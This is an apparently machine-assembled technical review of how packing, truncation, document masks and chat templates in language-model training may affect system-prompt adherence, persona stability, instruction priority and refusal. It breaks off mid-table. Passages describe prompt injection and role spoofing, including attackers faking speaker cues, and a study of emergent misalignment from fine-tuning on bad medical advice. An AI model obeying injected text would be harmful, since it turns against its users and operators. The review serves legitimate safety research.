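# How Data Packing, Truncation, Document Boundaries and Chat Templates Affect Safety-Relevant Behaviour in Language Models

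## From raw text to training sequences, and the behaviours at stake

A language model learns from training sequences. Each is a fixed-length run of tokens that the model processes as one unit, and a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Documents and conversations vary in length, so developers have to join some and cut others. They also have to mark where each begins and ends and, for conversations, record who said what. Packing means placing several documents or conversations in one training sequence. Truncation means cutting a document or conversation and either discarding the remainder or putting it in another training sequence. A chat template is the fixed format that turns a list of messages into one stream of tokens. Developers make these choices mostly to limit computing costs, but the choices may also affect how well the finished model obeys its standing instructions,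 keeps its character, ranks conflicting instructions and refuses harmful requests.

There is good experimental evidence that chat templates affect safety-relevant behaviour. There is very little for packing, because few experiments have varied packing and measured safety. Existing comparisons measure other kinds of performance. *Packing Analysis* (2024) evaluates fine-tuned models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on knowledge, reasoning and coding, and with ratings by GPT models. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports mixed effects on maths, science and code. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) tests models on questions that require combining several facts. *LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that packing and a related choice about the training loss significantly improve general performance.

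### Documents: pretraining

Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example conversations, and in preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. At every stage, a program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning share one task, next-token prediction. Given all the tokens up to some point, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used open-source training tool, gives the loss for a sequence of $T$ tokens as

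$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. A token that the model gave a low probability adds a lot to the sum.

Attention lets the model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. It reaches only tokens in the same training sequence, which can be no longer than the context limit, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. Position numbers record the order of the tokens.

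Few documents match the context limit. A developer could top up each short one with padding, meaning filler tokens that bring it to the required length, but the computer would then spend much of its time on filler. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, describe the common alternative. Developers add a boundary token, a special token that marks where a document begins or ends, then join all the documents into one stream and chop the stream into pieces of exactly the context length. This wastes nothing, and it cuts documents wherever the chop happens to fall. The paper's illustration has five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a limit of 8. Chopping breaks three of them, though only the first is too long to fit. (Best-fit packing, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, arranges documents so that only the overlong ones get cut.)

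Packing also puts unrelated documents side by side. Under the standard attention rule, each token can draw on everything earlier in its training sequence, including text from other documents. A document mask limits each token's attention to its own document. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean language model, gives an average of 44.48% on general benchmarks with a document mask and 43.38% without one. The closest of these benchmarks to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

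### Conversations: fine-tuning and preference training

Developers store a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role, the label saying who produced it: system, user, assistant or tool, the last of these for material such as a web page that the model has fetched. The system message holds the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation. The chat template then flattens the list. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* has an example about the moon and the sun. With a short system prompt added, and counting each word or punctuation mark as one token, it comes to a stream of 22 tokens:

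> *system marker* · Answer · briefly · . · *end marker* · *user marker* · Which · is · bigger · , · the · moon · or · the · sun · ? · *end marker* · *assistant marker* · The · sun · . · *end marker*

The model receives only this stream, so only the tokens indicate who is speaking. Templates differ between models, even between two fine-tuned from the same base, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. When someone uses the finished model, the software ends the stream at the assistant marker and the model continues from there.

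The loss mask then determines which tokens the model learns to predict. If the mask includes only the assistant's words, the loss is computed on the last four tokens of the example, and the other eighteen serve only as context.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) rendered 200,000 conversations, about 258 million tokens, with a chat template. They packed these into 31,402 training sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about six conversations per sequence, and computed loss only on assistant responses.

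The default settings are rather different. Version 1.12 of the Hugging Face tool cuts each conversation at 1,024 tokens, keeping the start, and does not pack. For ordinary conversation data, it computes the loss on every token, including system prompts and user messages. Keeping the start preserves the system prompt but loses the end of any conversation that exceeds the limit. If the limit were 18 tokens, the example above would keep its question and lose its whole answer.

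Preference training starts from one prompt with two answers. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes the most common offline method, direct preference optimisation. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score:

$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The model under training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage, so the score measures how much more likely the answer has become since then. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

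$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Training widens the gap between the two answers, in practice mostly by making the rejected one less likely. The chat template applies as it does in fine-tuning, and the length limit covers the prompt and answer together. Packing is mostly absent at this stage because the library offers it only for supervised fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*. Packing therefore matters in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, templates in the two later stages, and truncation in all three.

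### Four behaviours and how researchers measure them

A disposition is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour across many prompts. Four of them concern safety most directly here.

**System-prompt adherence** is how well a model follows its system prompt. One common test, Multifaceted-Bench, pairs the same user instruction with several system messages and checks whether each reply fits the message it was given; *SyRuP* (2026) uses it as the main measure. A model can score well on such a test when nothing conflicts with the system prompt, so *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, separates requests that agree with the system message from requests that conflict with it. In its tests, turning on extended reasoning tended to help the GPT-5.4 models but often made Claude models worse, most of all on conflicting requests.

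**Persona stability** is how well a model keeps its assigned or default character over a long conversation. Of the four behaviours, it has the weakest measures. O'Brien and colleagues asked a model "What are your goals?" 300 times and graded the answers, which samples the default character but doesn't test whether it lasts through fifty exchanges. Long-conversation benchmarks measure instruction following, which is only a proxy for persona stability because a model may keep writing short answers, as instructed, long after it has dropped its assigned character. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found that adherence to users' constraints declines over long conversations, with accuracy falling by more than 40% when several constraints apply at once. *One Battle After Another* (2025) counts how many turns a model lasts before it stops following instructions; Gemini-3-pro lasted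 nearly five fewer turns without a system prompt.

**Instruction priority** is which instruction a model follows when two sources conflict. According to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, system prompts should take priority over user messages, and models should treat tool outputs as information, never as commands. Researchers test this with staged conflicts, such as the rule-following part of the IHEval benchmark, or with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in lower-ranking text such as a web page. In its injection tests, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often the model carries out the same task for a genuine user. This control is useful because a model that would refuse the task from anyone has not shown that it can tell a user from a web page.

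**Refusal** means declining harmful requests. Test sets include AdvBench, with 520 direct requests, and StrongREJECT, with 313, and a second model usually judges the replies. Scoring rules vary even when papers use the same terms. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s, so their "attack success rate" excludes moderately harmful replies. StrongREJECT scores how convincing and specific a reply is as well as whether it refuses. Test prompts can also leak into training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts overlap with its safety corpus, compared with 2 of 520 for AdvBench.

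Refusing harmless requests is also an error, and it is easy to train a model to do it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the fine-tuning data and the model then answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely. A preprocessing change that raises refusal on harmful prompts needs to be tested on harmless ones before it is considered an improvement.

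### Three routes from preprocessing to behaviour

The first way data preparation can affect behaviour is by changing which text is in context when the model predicts a token. Suppose a document states a fact and a later sentence depends on it. If truncation puts the two in different training sequences, the model has to predict the later sentence without that fact. Ding and colleagues argue that this makes a model more likely to ignore relevant context even when it is present. Truncation can also remove a system prompt. If the prompt told the assistant to speak like a pirate, the remaining example trains the model to do so by default.

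A second route is the weight of each token in the loss. This could matter a great deal for refusal, because standard safety training often concentrates its effect in the first few tokens of an answer, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) notes from earlier work. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) points out that even with packing, the number of tokens that count toward the loss can vary significantly from one small batch to another. Depending on how the software averages the loss, the same refusal may then carry more weight in one batch than in the next without anyone intending it.

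Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, tested this route by changing the loss mask but not the text. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on bad medical advice, which is known to cause harmful answers on unrelated subjects too (emergent misalignment). When the loss covered every response token, 8.6% of answers to non-medical questions were misaligned. Removing the loss from a random 40% of response tokens left the rate at 8.0%. Removing it instead from the 40% whose probability the harmful fine-tuning had raised most lowered the rate to 0.4%, and a small Qwen model showed the same pattern. The result is unlikely to be noise, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, there was one training run per condition, and the targeted mask removed more of the total loss than the random one did.

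The third route is through which formats appear together with which behaviour in training. In ordinary chat data, the markers, role labels and writing style all indicate the same speaker. Edelman and colleagues observe that a model can therefore do almost perfectly in training by identifying the speaker from any of these cues, including ones an attacker can fake. Refusal may depend on format in a similar way. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 138 models after fine-tuning on harmless data. In all of them, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the last token of the request. But at the last token of the template, just before the answer begins, the models whose refusal had weakened kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation.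 This locates the failure near the template but does not show that a different template would have prevented it.

### Grades of evidence

Evidence is direct when an experiment varies the preprocessing choice and measures the safety-relevant behaviour itself. Lyu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a 2023 model, on school maths problems under different templates and then sent it harmful requests. With a safety prompt in the template during both training and testing, the attack success rate rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 18.08%. When they used the safety prompt only in testing, the rate was 1.08%. The *TAME* result provides direct evidence about the loss mask.

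Evidence is indirect when an experiment varied the choice but measured a related ability, or measured the behaviour after a related change. Ding and colleagues pretrained models on documents with fewer cuts and found a 16.8% relative gain in following the provided context. Obeying a system prompt presumably draws on the same ability, but they did not test that.

A conjecture is an effect inferred from a mechanism but not tested by any experiment found so far. For example, Hugging Face's *Padding-free training* warns that if document boundary information is missing, the software treats a whole batch as one sequence and raises no error. Tokens in one conversation could then attend to system prompts from others, most of which would be irrelevant, and a model might learn to give system prompts less weight in general. The mechanism is plausible and the bug is easy to introduce, but whether it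 weakens system-prompt adherence, and by how much, is unknown.

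## Fitting documents into fixed-length sequences without cutting them

Most of the evidence that cutting documents weakens a model's use of context comes from one set of experiments by Ding and colleagues. They compared their own method, best-fit packing, with the common concatenate-then-split method, which joins documents together and cuts the result into fixed-length sequences. The two methods need nearly the same amount of computing, so a developer gives up very little by switching to best-fit packing.

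### How the two methods fill a sequence

The five documents in the paper's example have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, and the limit is 8 tokens per sequence. If we ignore boundary tokens, concatenate-then-split joins the documents into 31 tokens and cuts after the 8th, 16th and 24th. The first cut falls inside the 14-token document, the second splits the 7-token document after its second token, and the third splits the 5-token document after its third. This makes four sequences, with one empty place at the end of the last.

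Best-fit packing first splits any document longer than a sequence, so the 14-token document becomes pieces of 8 and 6 tokens. It then sorts these pieces and the unsplit documents from longest to shortest. Each one goes into the fullest sequence that still has room for it, or into a new sequence if none does.

1. The 8-token piece fills sequence A.
2. The 7-token document opens sequence B and leaves 1 place free.
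3. The 6-token piece opens sequence C and leaves 2.
4. The 5-token document opens sequence D and leaves 3.
5. The 3-token document fits exactly into D.
6. The 2-token document fits exactly into C.

There are again four sequences and one empty place, which a padding token fills. Only the 14-token document is in pieces.

Finding the smallest possible number of sequences is a version of the bin-packing problem, which has no known fast exact solution. The sort-and-place rule is an approximation that can need about 11/9 of the minimum in the worst case. It does much better on real text because most documents are short, and short documents fill gaps well. On RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, concatenation gave about 260 million sequences at a limit of 2,048 tokens, and best-fit packing added 6,253, or 0.0024%. At 8,192 tokens, it added 411 to about 65 million. On the Stack, a collection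 of code, it added 0.0028%. The sorting and placing is also fast, taking about three hours for a billion documents on a single processor thread.

### What fewer cuts did to the models

Ding and colleagues pretrained three pairs of models, training one model in each pair on concatenated documents and the other on packed ones. Two pairs were text models with 13 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, one pair with a sequence limit of 2,048 tokens and the other with a limit of 8,192. The third pair were code models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens with a limit of 2,048. The evaluation covered 22 tasks, and the researchers called a difference significant when a paired t-test gave p < 0.05. Because the paper gives one result per model, these tests account for chance in the choice of questions but not for random variation between pretraining runs.

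In two of the tasks, the context conflicts with what the model has memorised. NQ-Swap replaces the true answer to a question with another name in the accompanying passage, and the model scores only if it gives the replacement. MemoTrap gives an instruction that conflicts with memorised text, such as to end a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word.

| Test | Concatenated, 2,048 | Packed, 2,048 | Concatenated, 8,192 | Packed, 8,192 |
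|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 45.62% | 51.03% | 47.07% | 50.04% |
| MemoTrap | 35.58% | 41.56% | 37.61% | 40.28% |
| Reading comprehension, average of 8 tests | 46.71% | 48.92% | 47.13% | 49.03% |
| Common sense and factual recall, average of 6 tests | 64.38% | 64.84% | 63.47% | 64.14% |
| Sentences per news summary (prompt asked for 3) | 4.89 | 3.13 | 3.72 | 3.23 |

All four gains on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap are significant, and no task got significantly worse. Scores rose most where the model had to take the answer from the prompt and barely changed where it could answer from memory, which fits the proposed mechanism. Natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, also improved. On RTE, one of the two inference tests, accuracy rose from 55.74% to 60.28% at the shorter limit.

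The code models give the cleanest test of the mechanism. If a cut separates the line that defines a variable from the line that uses it, the second training sequence contains an undefined name. A model trained on many such sequences should write undefined names itself, and an ordinary program checker can count them without relying on another model's judgement. Packing documents without cutting them reduced the share of generated programs with at least one undefined name from 5.10% to 2.41% on the HumanEval programming test, and from 9.52% to 3.97% on MBPP, a similar test. The packed model also solved more problems. With 100 attempts per HumanEval problem, it solved 40.57% of them, compared with 35.28% for the baseline.

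The summary lengths are harder to interpret because the experiment doesn't distinguish between two explanations. Ding and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the model follows an explicit instruction better. But a model can also write too much because it hasn't learned well how long texts are, which it can only learn from sequences that contain both the beginning and the end of a text.

In all of these comparisons, the packed models had a document mask and the concatenated models did not, so the main results combine the effects of packing and masking. To separate these effects, Ding and colleagues trained one more text model at the shorter limit, on concatenated documents with a mask.

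| Training data | Perplexity | Context following | Reading comprehension | Summarisation (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenated, no mask | 9.64 | 40.60% | 46.71% | 12.16 |
| Concatenated, mask | 9.53 | 42.41% | 47.92% | 11.79 |
| Packed, mask | 9.53 | 46.30% | 48.92% | 13.14 |

The context-following score here is the average of NQ-Swap and MemoTrap. The mask alone raised it by 1.8 points, and adding the packing raised it by another 3.9, for a total gain of 5.7. The paper doesn't test packing without the mask, so packing may help less on its own. The mask alone slightly lowered the score for summaries.

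Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The two masked models differ by almost four points in context following but have the same perplexity, 9.53, so a team that judged its packing by perplexity or validation loss would have missed the difference.

The benefit is also smaller at the longer sequence limit. On NQ-Swap it falls from 5.4 points at 2,048 tokens to 3.0 at 8,192, and on MemoTrap from 6.0 to 2.7. This makes sense, because sequences four times as long need only a quarter as many cuts. Two limits are too few to establish a trend, but pretraining now often uses 8,192 tokens or more, and the gain from packing ordinary web text at those lengths is probably closer to the smaller figures.

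### A toy model of a missing beginning

Ding and colleagues also describe a simple random process, which generates strings of 0s and 1s, for which they can calculate the harm from truncation exactly. A fair coin toss decides the first symbol, $X_0$. Each later symbol equals $X_0$ with probability $p > 1/2$ and takes the opposite value with probability $q = 1 - p$. The first symbol therefore determines the probabilities for all later symbols, much as a definition in a real document affects the text that follows it.

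One model trains on whole strings and another on strings that have lost $X_0$. Both have unlimited data and fit it perfectly. In the test, both see a string from its true beginning and have to predict the next symbol. The whole-string model has learned that only the first symbol matters, so its expected loss is the same at every position:

$$-p\log p - q\log q$$

The cut-string model has never had a first symbol to learn from. In its training data, every visible symbol was a noisy copy of something out of sight, and its predictions still assume this. Say that $p = 0.9$ and the one visible symbol is a 0. Under the cut-string model's assumption, the hidden symbol is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The next symbol is then 0 with probability

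$$p^2 + q^2 = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$$

The true probability is 0.9. With natural logarithms, which give the loss in units called nats, the expected losses are

$$\text{whole strings: } -0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.325$$

$$\text{cut strings: } -0.9\ln 0.82 - 0.1\ln 0.18 \approx 0.350$$

The missing symbol therefore raises the cut-string model's loss by about 8%, even though the symbol is present in the test. With two visible symbols, the loss rises to 0.362. If the second symbol contradicts the first, the cut-string model treats them as equally good evidence and predicts even odds, when the first alone should determine the prediction. The loss then falls to 0.342 with three symbols and approaches 0.325 as more are added and the majority makes the value of $X_0$ clear. This takes more symbols when $p$ is lower.

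The toy process supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size. The cut-string model never trained on a whole string, whereas a real model trains on a mixture of whole and cut documents, and a boundary token can mark where a document truly begins.

### Later comparisons

The closest thing to an independent replication is in an appendix to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open coding model. The Qwen team trained on 73 billion tokens with each method, then had the models write patches for real software bugs. They measured how closely each patch resembled the correct one and how often the model produced no patch.

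Concatenate-then-split broke up 30.2% of the documents. Its patches had an average similarity of 16.68%, and 38.94% of them were empty. Best-fit packing raised similarity to 17.82% and lowered empty patches to 36.26%. This agrees with Ding and colleagues, but the gain is small and the team reports no significance tests. Another variant padded the end of each sequence so that no document was split, which used 22% more tokens. Its patches had an average similarity of 16.86%, about the same as with concatenation, but only 34.44% were empty.

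Changing how documents over the length limit were handled produced much larger gains. Splitting them in advance into full-length pieces raised similarity to 20.17% and reduced empty patches to 25.01%. Dropping them gave 20.84% and 24.34%. The report doesn't explain how plain best-fit packing handled these documents, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. On this evidence, keeping documents whole helps coding models a little, and how overlong ones are handled may matter more.

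*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, also reports that best-fit packing helps with long documents. Its developers used concatenate-then-split for most of training and switched to best-fit packing when they extended the context limit from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. At that stage, concatenate-then-split produces pieces that are shorter, on average, than the original documents. Best-fit packing substantially improved scores on long-context benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can find and combine information in a long input.

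In *Refining Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters on Wikipedia text, with sequence limits of only 32, 64 and 128 tokens. They compared concatenation with padding, where each sequence holds text from only one document. Padding gave lower perplexity at every limit (82.55 against 102.42 at 128 tokens) but needed more training steps (20,496 against 14,056). They also varied the size of the pieces that they shuffled before assembling sequences. At a limit of 64 tokens, perplexity rose from 118 with full-length pieces to 157 with half-length pieces and 207 with quarter-length pieces, because the shorter pieces filled each sequence with unrelated fragments.

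That last result shows that breaking up context hurts, at least when the breakage is severe. But padding is a different remedy from best-fit packing, and in this experiment it still cut long documents. The version published at an Association for Computational Linguistics workshop, *Optimizing Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models* (2026), also limits the claim about piece size to cases where the average document is longer than the limit, which it describes as the most common setup. In web pretraining, the average document seems to be shorter than the limit, since the RefinedWeb figures above work out at roughly 530 tokens per document, well under a limit of 2,048. The study also measured only perplexity, which did not reflect the effect of packing in Ding and colleagues' ablation.

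### Which open models use best-fit packing

Several open-model reports from 2025 and 2026 describe best-fit packing, mostly in the later stages of training. *EstLLM* (2026), on models adapted to Estonian, uses it for continued pretraining at 4,096 tokens, and *PRISM* (2026) uses it to extend the context limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), citing Ding and colleagues, instead packs documents to minimise truncation in pretraining itself.

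Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using both methods. For pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens, Reflection kept concatenate-then-split, with 16,000-token sequences and a document mask, but it cut long documents at new random points on each pass and shuffled the pieces thoroughly. Two passages separated by a cut on one pass may therefore be together on the next. In smaller models, this made training smoother and slightly more efficient than ordinary concatenation, but the report does not compare it with best-fit packing.

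For midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more selective data, Reflection switched to a best-fit method because it found keeping samples whole "beneficial". Reflection gives no figures for the benefit and warns that padding can be non-trivial. The algorithm keeps a limited number of sequences open and pads them all as soon as a document fits in none of them, and the attention software needs extra padding for alignment. The tiny overhead Ding and colleagues report therefore depends on their implementation and data, and other versions can waste more space.

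In supervised fine-tuning, *K2-V2* (2025) reports no truncation and less than 0.004% padding. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also packs conversations without truncating or splitting any, and reports that this reduces hallucinations.

These teams differ on how to handle documents that are too long for any sequence. Qwen splits them into full-length pieces, and *PRISM* allows the pieces to overlap. K2-V2 and Beam's midtraining leave them out. Leaving them out avoids cutting them, but the model then never trains on the longest material. For conversations, that material may include the cases where an assistant has to keep following its instructions throughout a long conversation.

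### From following a passage to obeying a system prompt

Like the altered passage in NQ-Swap, a system prompt comes early and should govern the text that follows. The rise from 45.6% to 51.0% could therefore be read as better instruction following. MemoTrap and the summary lengths are the best support for this reading, since both require the model to carry out an instruction rather than just find a fact.

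In the toy process, the cut-string model wrongly gives the opening symbol no more weight than the ones after it. A language model that often sees text without its beginning might likewise give too little weight to openings, including system prompts. The Qwen team makes a related argument about tools. In a record of an AI agent at work, the tool definitions and the rules for calling the tools usually appear only at the start, so a random cut separates later calls from them. If that is right, models trained on cut records should break the tool-calling format more often. The team measured patch similarity, which is a poor test of this because patches can fail for many other reasons.

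There are also good reasons for doubt. Ding and colleagues tested base models, which have only been pretrained, with no chat template or system role. Post-training, the later stages of training, teaches instruction following directly and might erase a five-point difference or build on it. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison after post-training, and neither Ding and colleagues nor the Qwen team measured refusal or any other safety behaviour in their packing experiments. Safety scores for finished models don't show the effect of packing on its own. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, for example, but that is the result of a complete training recipe, and packing is a small part of it.

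NQ-Swap also tests a different kind of conflict, in which text in the context contradicts what the model learned in training. When a user contradicts a system prompt, both instructions are in the context, and better use of context doesn't determine which one the model should follow. The same is true of prompt injection. A model scores well on NQ-Swap by accepting an altered passage, which is not obviously a good habit in a model that reads hostile web pages. Best-fit packing could conceivably make a model both more faithful to its system prompt and easier to hijack.

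The evidence that best-fit packing improves system-prompt adherence is therefore indirect, though reasonably good for indirect evidence. Any effect on instruction priority is conjecture, and even its direction is unclear. Effects on persona stability and refusal are also conjecture, supported by a weaker argument.

Some alignment researchers already control for packing. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) packed documents into sequences of 8,192 tokens for midtraining but turned packing off for the fine-tuning that followed. Packing changes which examples the model processes together in a small batch, and the researchers did not want this to distort the comparison between conditions.

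## Marking document boundaries and deciding what each document can see

Best-fit packing keeps documents whole, but each document still shares its training sequence with others, which are usually unrelated. Developers must therefore decide whether a document's tokens can attend to neighbouring documents, how to number token positions, and which boundary tokens to add. Hiding unrelated neighbours usually helps in pretraining. Any effect of these choices on how a finished assistant behaves is much more speculative.

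### The options for two packed documents

Suppose a training sequence holds two documents of two tokens each, A1 A2 and B1 B2, with an end token after each document. In the grid below, each row is a token the model is processing, and each column is a token it might attend to. Filled circles mark pairs that are always allowed, and hollow circles mark pairs that are allowed only without a document mask.

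| | A1 | A2 | End | B1 | B2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | ● | | | | | |
| **A2** | ● | ● | | | | |
| **End** | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| **B1** | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | | |
| **B2** | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | |
| **End** | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● |

Full causal attention, in which each token can draw on everything before it, allows all 21 pairs. A document mask allows 12. In either case, each attention head (one of the many units in a model that move information between tokens) computes a weighted average over the visible tokens:

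$$o_i = \sum_{j \in V(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in V(i)} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

$V(i)$ is the set of tokens visible from position $i$, $s_{ij}$ is a score for how well token $j$ matches token $i$, and $v_j$ is the information token $j$ contributes. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ always sum to 1.

The mask changes what the model can see but not its prediction targets, so the model still has to predict B1 after the first end token, and nothing in document A helps it do so. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish model, lists this among four mistakes that can silently produce an incorrect model. *Beam Model Technical Report* avoids it by computing no loss on the first token of each new document. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) instead leaves end tokens out of the input and uses them only as targets. The target for A2 is then "end", the target for B1 is B2, and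 every input token has a sensible target.

Position numbers can run from 0 to 5 across the whole sequence or restart at B1. *MoganBert-TR* says they must restart, because otherwise a short document late in the sequence is numbered as if it had a long preceding context. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) describes a model whose numbers continue across documents, because the mask already separates the documents and distances within each one stay the same. For rotary position encoding, a common method in which attention scores depend only on the distance between two tokens, the second argument looks right. B1 and B2 are one step apart whether their numbers are 3 and 4 or 0 and 1. Restarting without a mask would be a mistake, though, because A2 would appear to come after B1.

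Finally, a developer chooses whether to put a start token before every document, at the beginning of every training sequence, or nowhere. Llama and Mistral models use a start token, while Qwen and Pythia models do not.

Developers long avoided document masks because they slowed training, but the slowdown is now small. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, measured it at 4% with software designed for the purpose, compared with 32% and 52% for two cruder implementations. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model, reports a slowdown of about 2% on a single test processor. Practice still varies, even within one project. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), an alignment experiment, packs ordinary web text without a mask but gives each safety-annotated document its own training sequence, so the model never processes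 safety material with unrelated text in its context.

### Pretraining with and without a mask

Zhao and colleagues made the most informative comparison. They pretrained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, packing the same documents in different ways. One model got random neighbours, another got neighbours from the same source (such as Wikipedia or GitHub), and a third got related neighbours found by keyword search. These three had no document mask. A fourth model had one, which makes the choice of neighbours nearly irrelevant. Position numbers continued across document boundaries in every model, so a change in numbering can't explain the mask's effect.

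These results are for sequences of 8,192 tokens. In-context learning means classifying texts after seeing worked examples in the prompt, and recall means answering trivia questions without a source.

| Training sequence | Perplexity | In-context learning | Recall | Reading and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbours, no mask | 9.07 | 62.43% | 7.99% | 29.60% |
| Same source, no mask | 8.85 | 65.96% | 7.92% | 30.03% |
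| Related neighbours, no mask | 8.29 | 69.47% | 8.23% | 32.71% |
| Document mask | 8.08 | 71.23% | 10.99% | 33.18% |

(The paper prints 34.54% as the reading average for related neighbours, but its six task scores average 32.71%.)

The mask gave the best average in every column. Code benefited most, with perplexity on GitHub text falling from 7.50 to 5.01. With shorter sequences of 2,048 tokens, the mask's lead over random neighbours was smaller on all four measures, and related neighbours did about as well as the mask. This makes sense because shorter sequences contain fewer neighbours. Ding and colleagues found the reverse for truncation, which did less damage as sequences got longer. Moving to longer sequences should therefore reduce the gain from best-fit packing and increase the gain from a mask.

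Each condition apparently had only one pretraining run, and the in-context scores are much noisier than the perplexity results. On some datasets, accuracy varied with the choice of worked examples alone, with a standard deviation of more than 13 points.

Other teams also found gains. In *KORMo*'s comparison, which used a model of 1.33 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens of English web text, the mask raised the average benchmark score from 43.38% to 44.48%. All nine scores rose, but unevenly. One version of TruthfulQA gained 2.8 points and the other 0.25, and the reading test RACE gained only 0.1. Also limiting attention to the last 1,024 tokens reduced the average to 43.59%, which removed most of the benefit. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) also reports better performance with a mask on sequences that mix compressed and ordinary text.

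### When neighbours help

Some developers deliberately let a model use earlier documents in a sequence when predicting later ones. For *In-context Pretraining*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) trained models of 0.3 to 7 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. They converted each document into a vector, found its nearest neighbours among 235 million documents, and used these to order the collection so that similar documents were close together and each appeared only once. They then cut the ordered collection into training sequences.

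The average score for in-context learning rose from 66.0% with random packing to 71.3%, and the average for reading comprehension rose from 37.6% to 43.2%. The score on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, more than doubled, from 10.5% to 21.9%. Recall didn't improve, as the score on questions without a source stayed at 17.0% on one test and fell from 49.3% to 48.0% on another.

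Shi and colleagues' results show that related neighbours are better than random ones, but they did not test a document mask, so the results don't show whether related neighbours are better than none. Zhao and colleagues compared related neighbours with a mask, and the mask usually did better. The exception was HotpotQA, where related neighbours scored 14.46% at the longer length and the mask scored 12.60%.

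*Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) applied the idea to languages. It describes a Korean-focused model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 85% of them English. The developers packed documents in different languages together and let attention cross between them, hoping that knowledge would transfer from English to Korean. When the model answered a question correctly in English, it also answered the Korean version correctly 77.5% of the time. The figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was 77.4%, after training on 17 trillion tokens. The result is impressive for so little data, but it is unknown how much attention between languages contributed. The developers also filtered their Korean text heavily and designed a new tokeniser, and their ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time) cover data quality, data diversity and vocabulary size but don't isolate attention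 between languages.

The strongest case for letting documents see each other comes from *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*. Its researchers took Gemma and Llama models of 2 to 8 billion parameters that had already had instruction training, and continued to pretrain them on Wikipedia articles. For each question in HotpotQA and a similar dataset, there is a list of articles, some needed for the answer and some distractors. The researchers packed articles from the same list together without a mask. They then fine-tuned the models to recall the relevant articles from memory before answering. For the Gemma model on HotpotQA, the results were:

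| Articles per sequence | Correct answers | Recalled articles with wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.64% | 15.52% |
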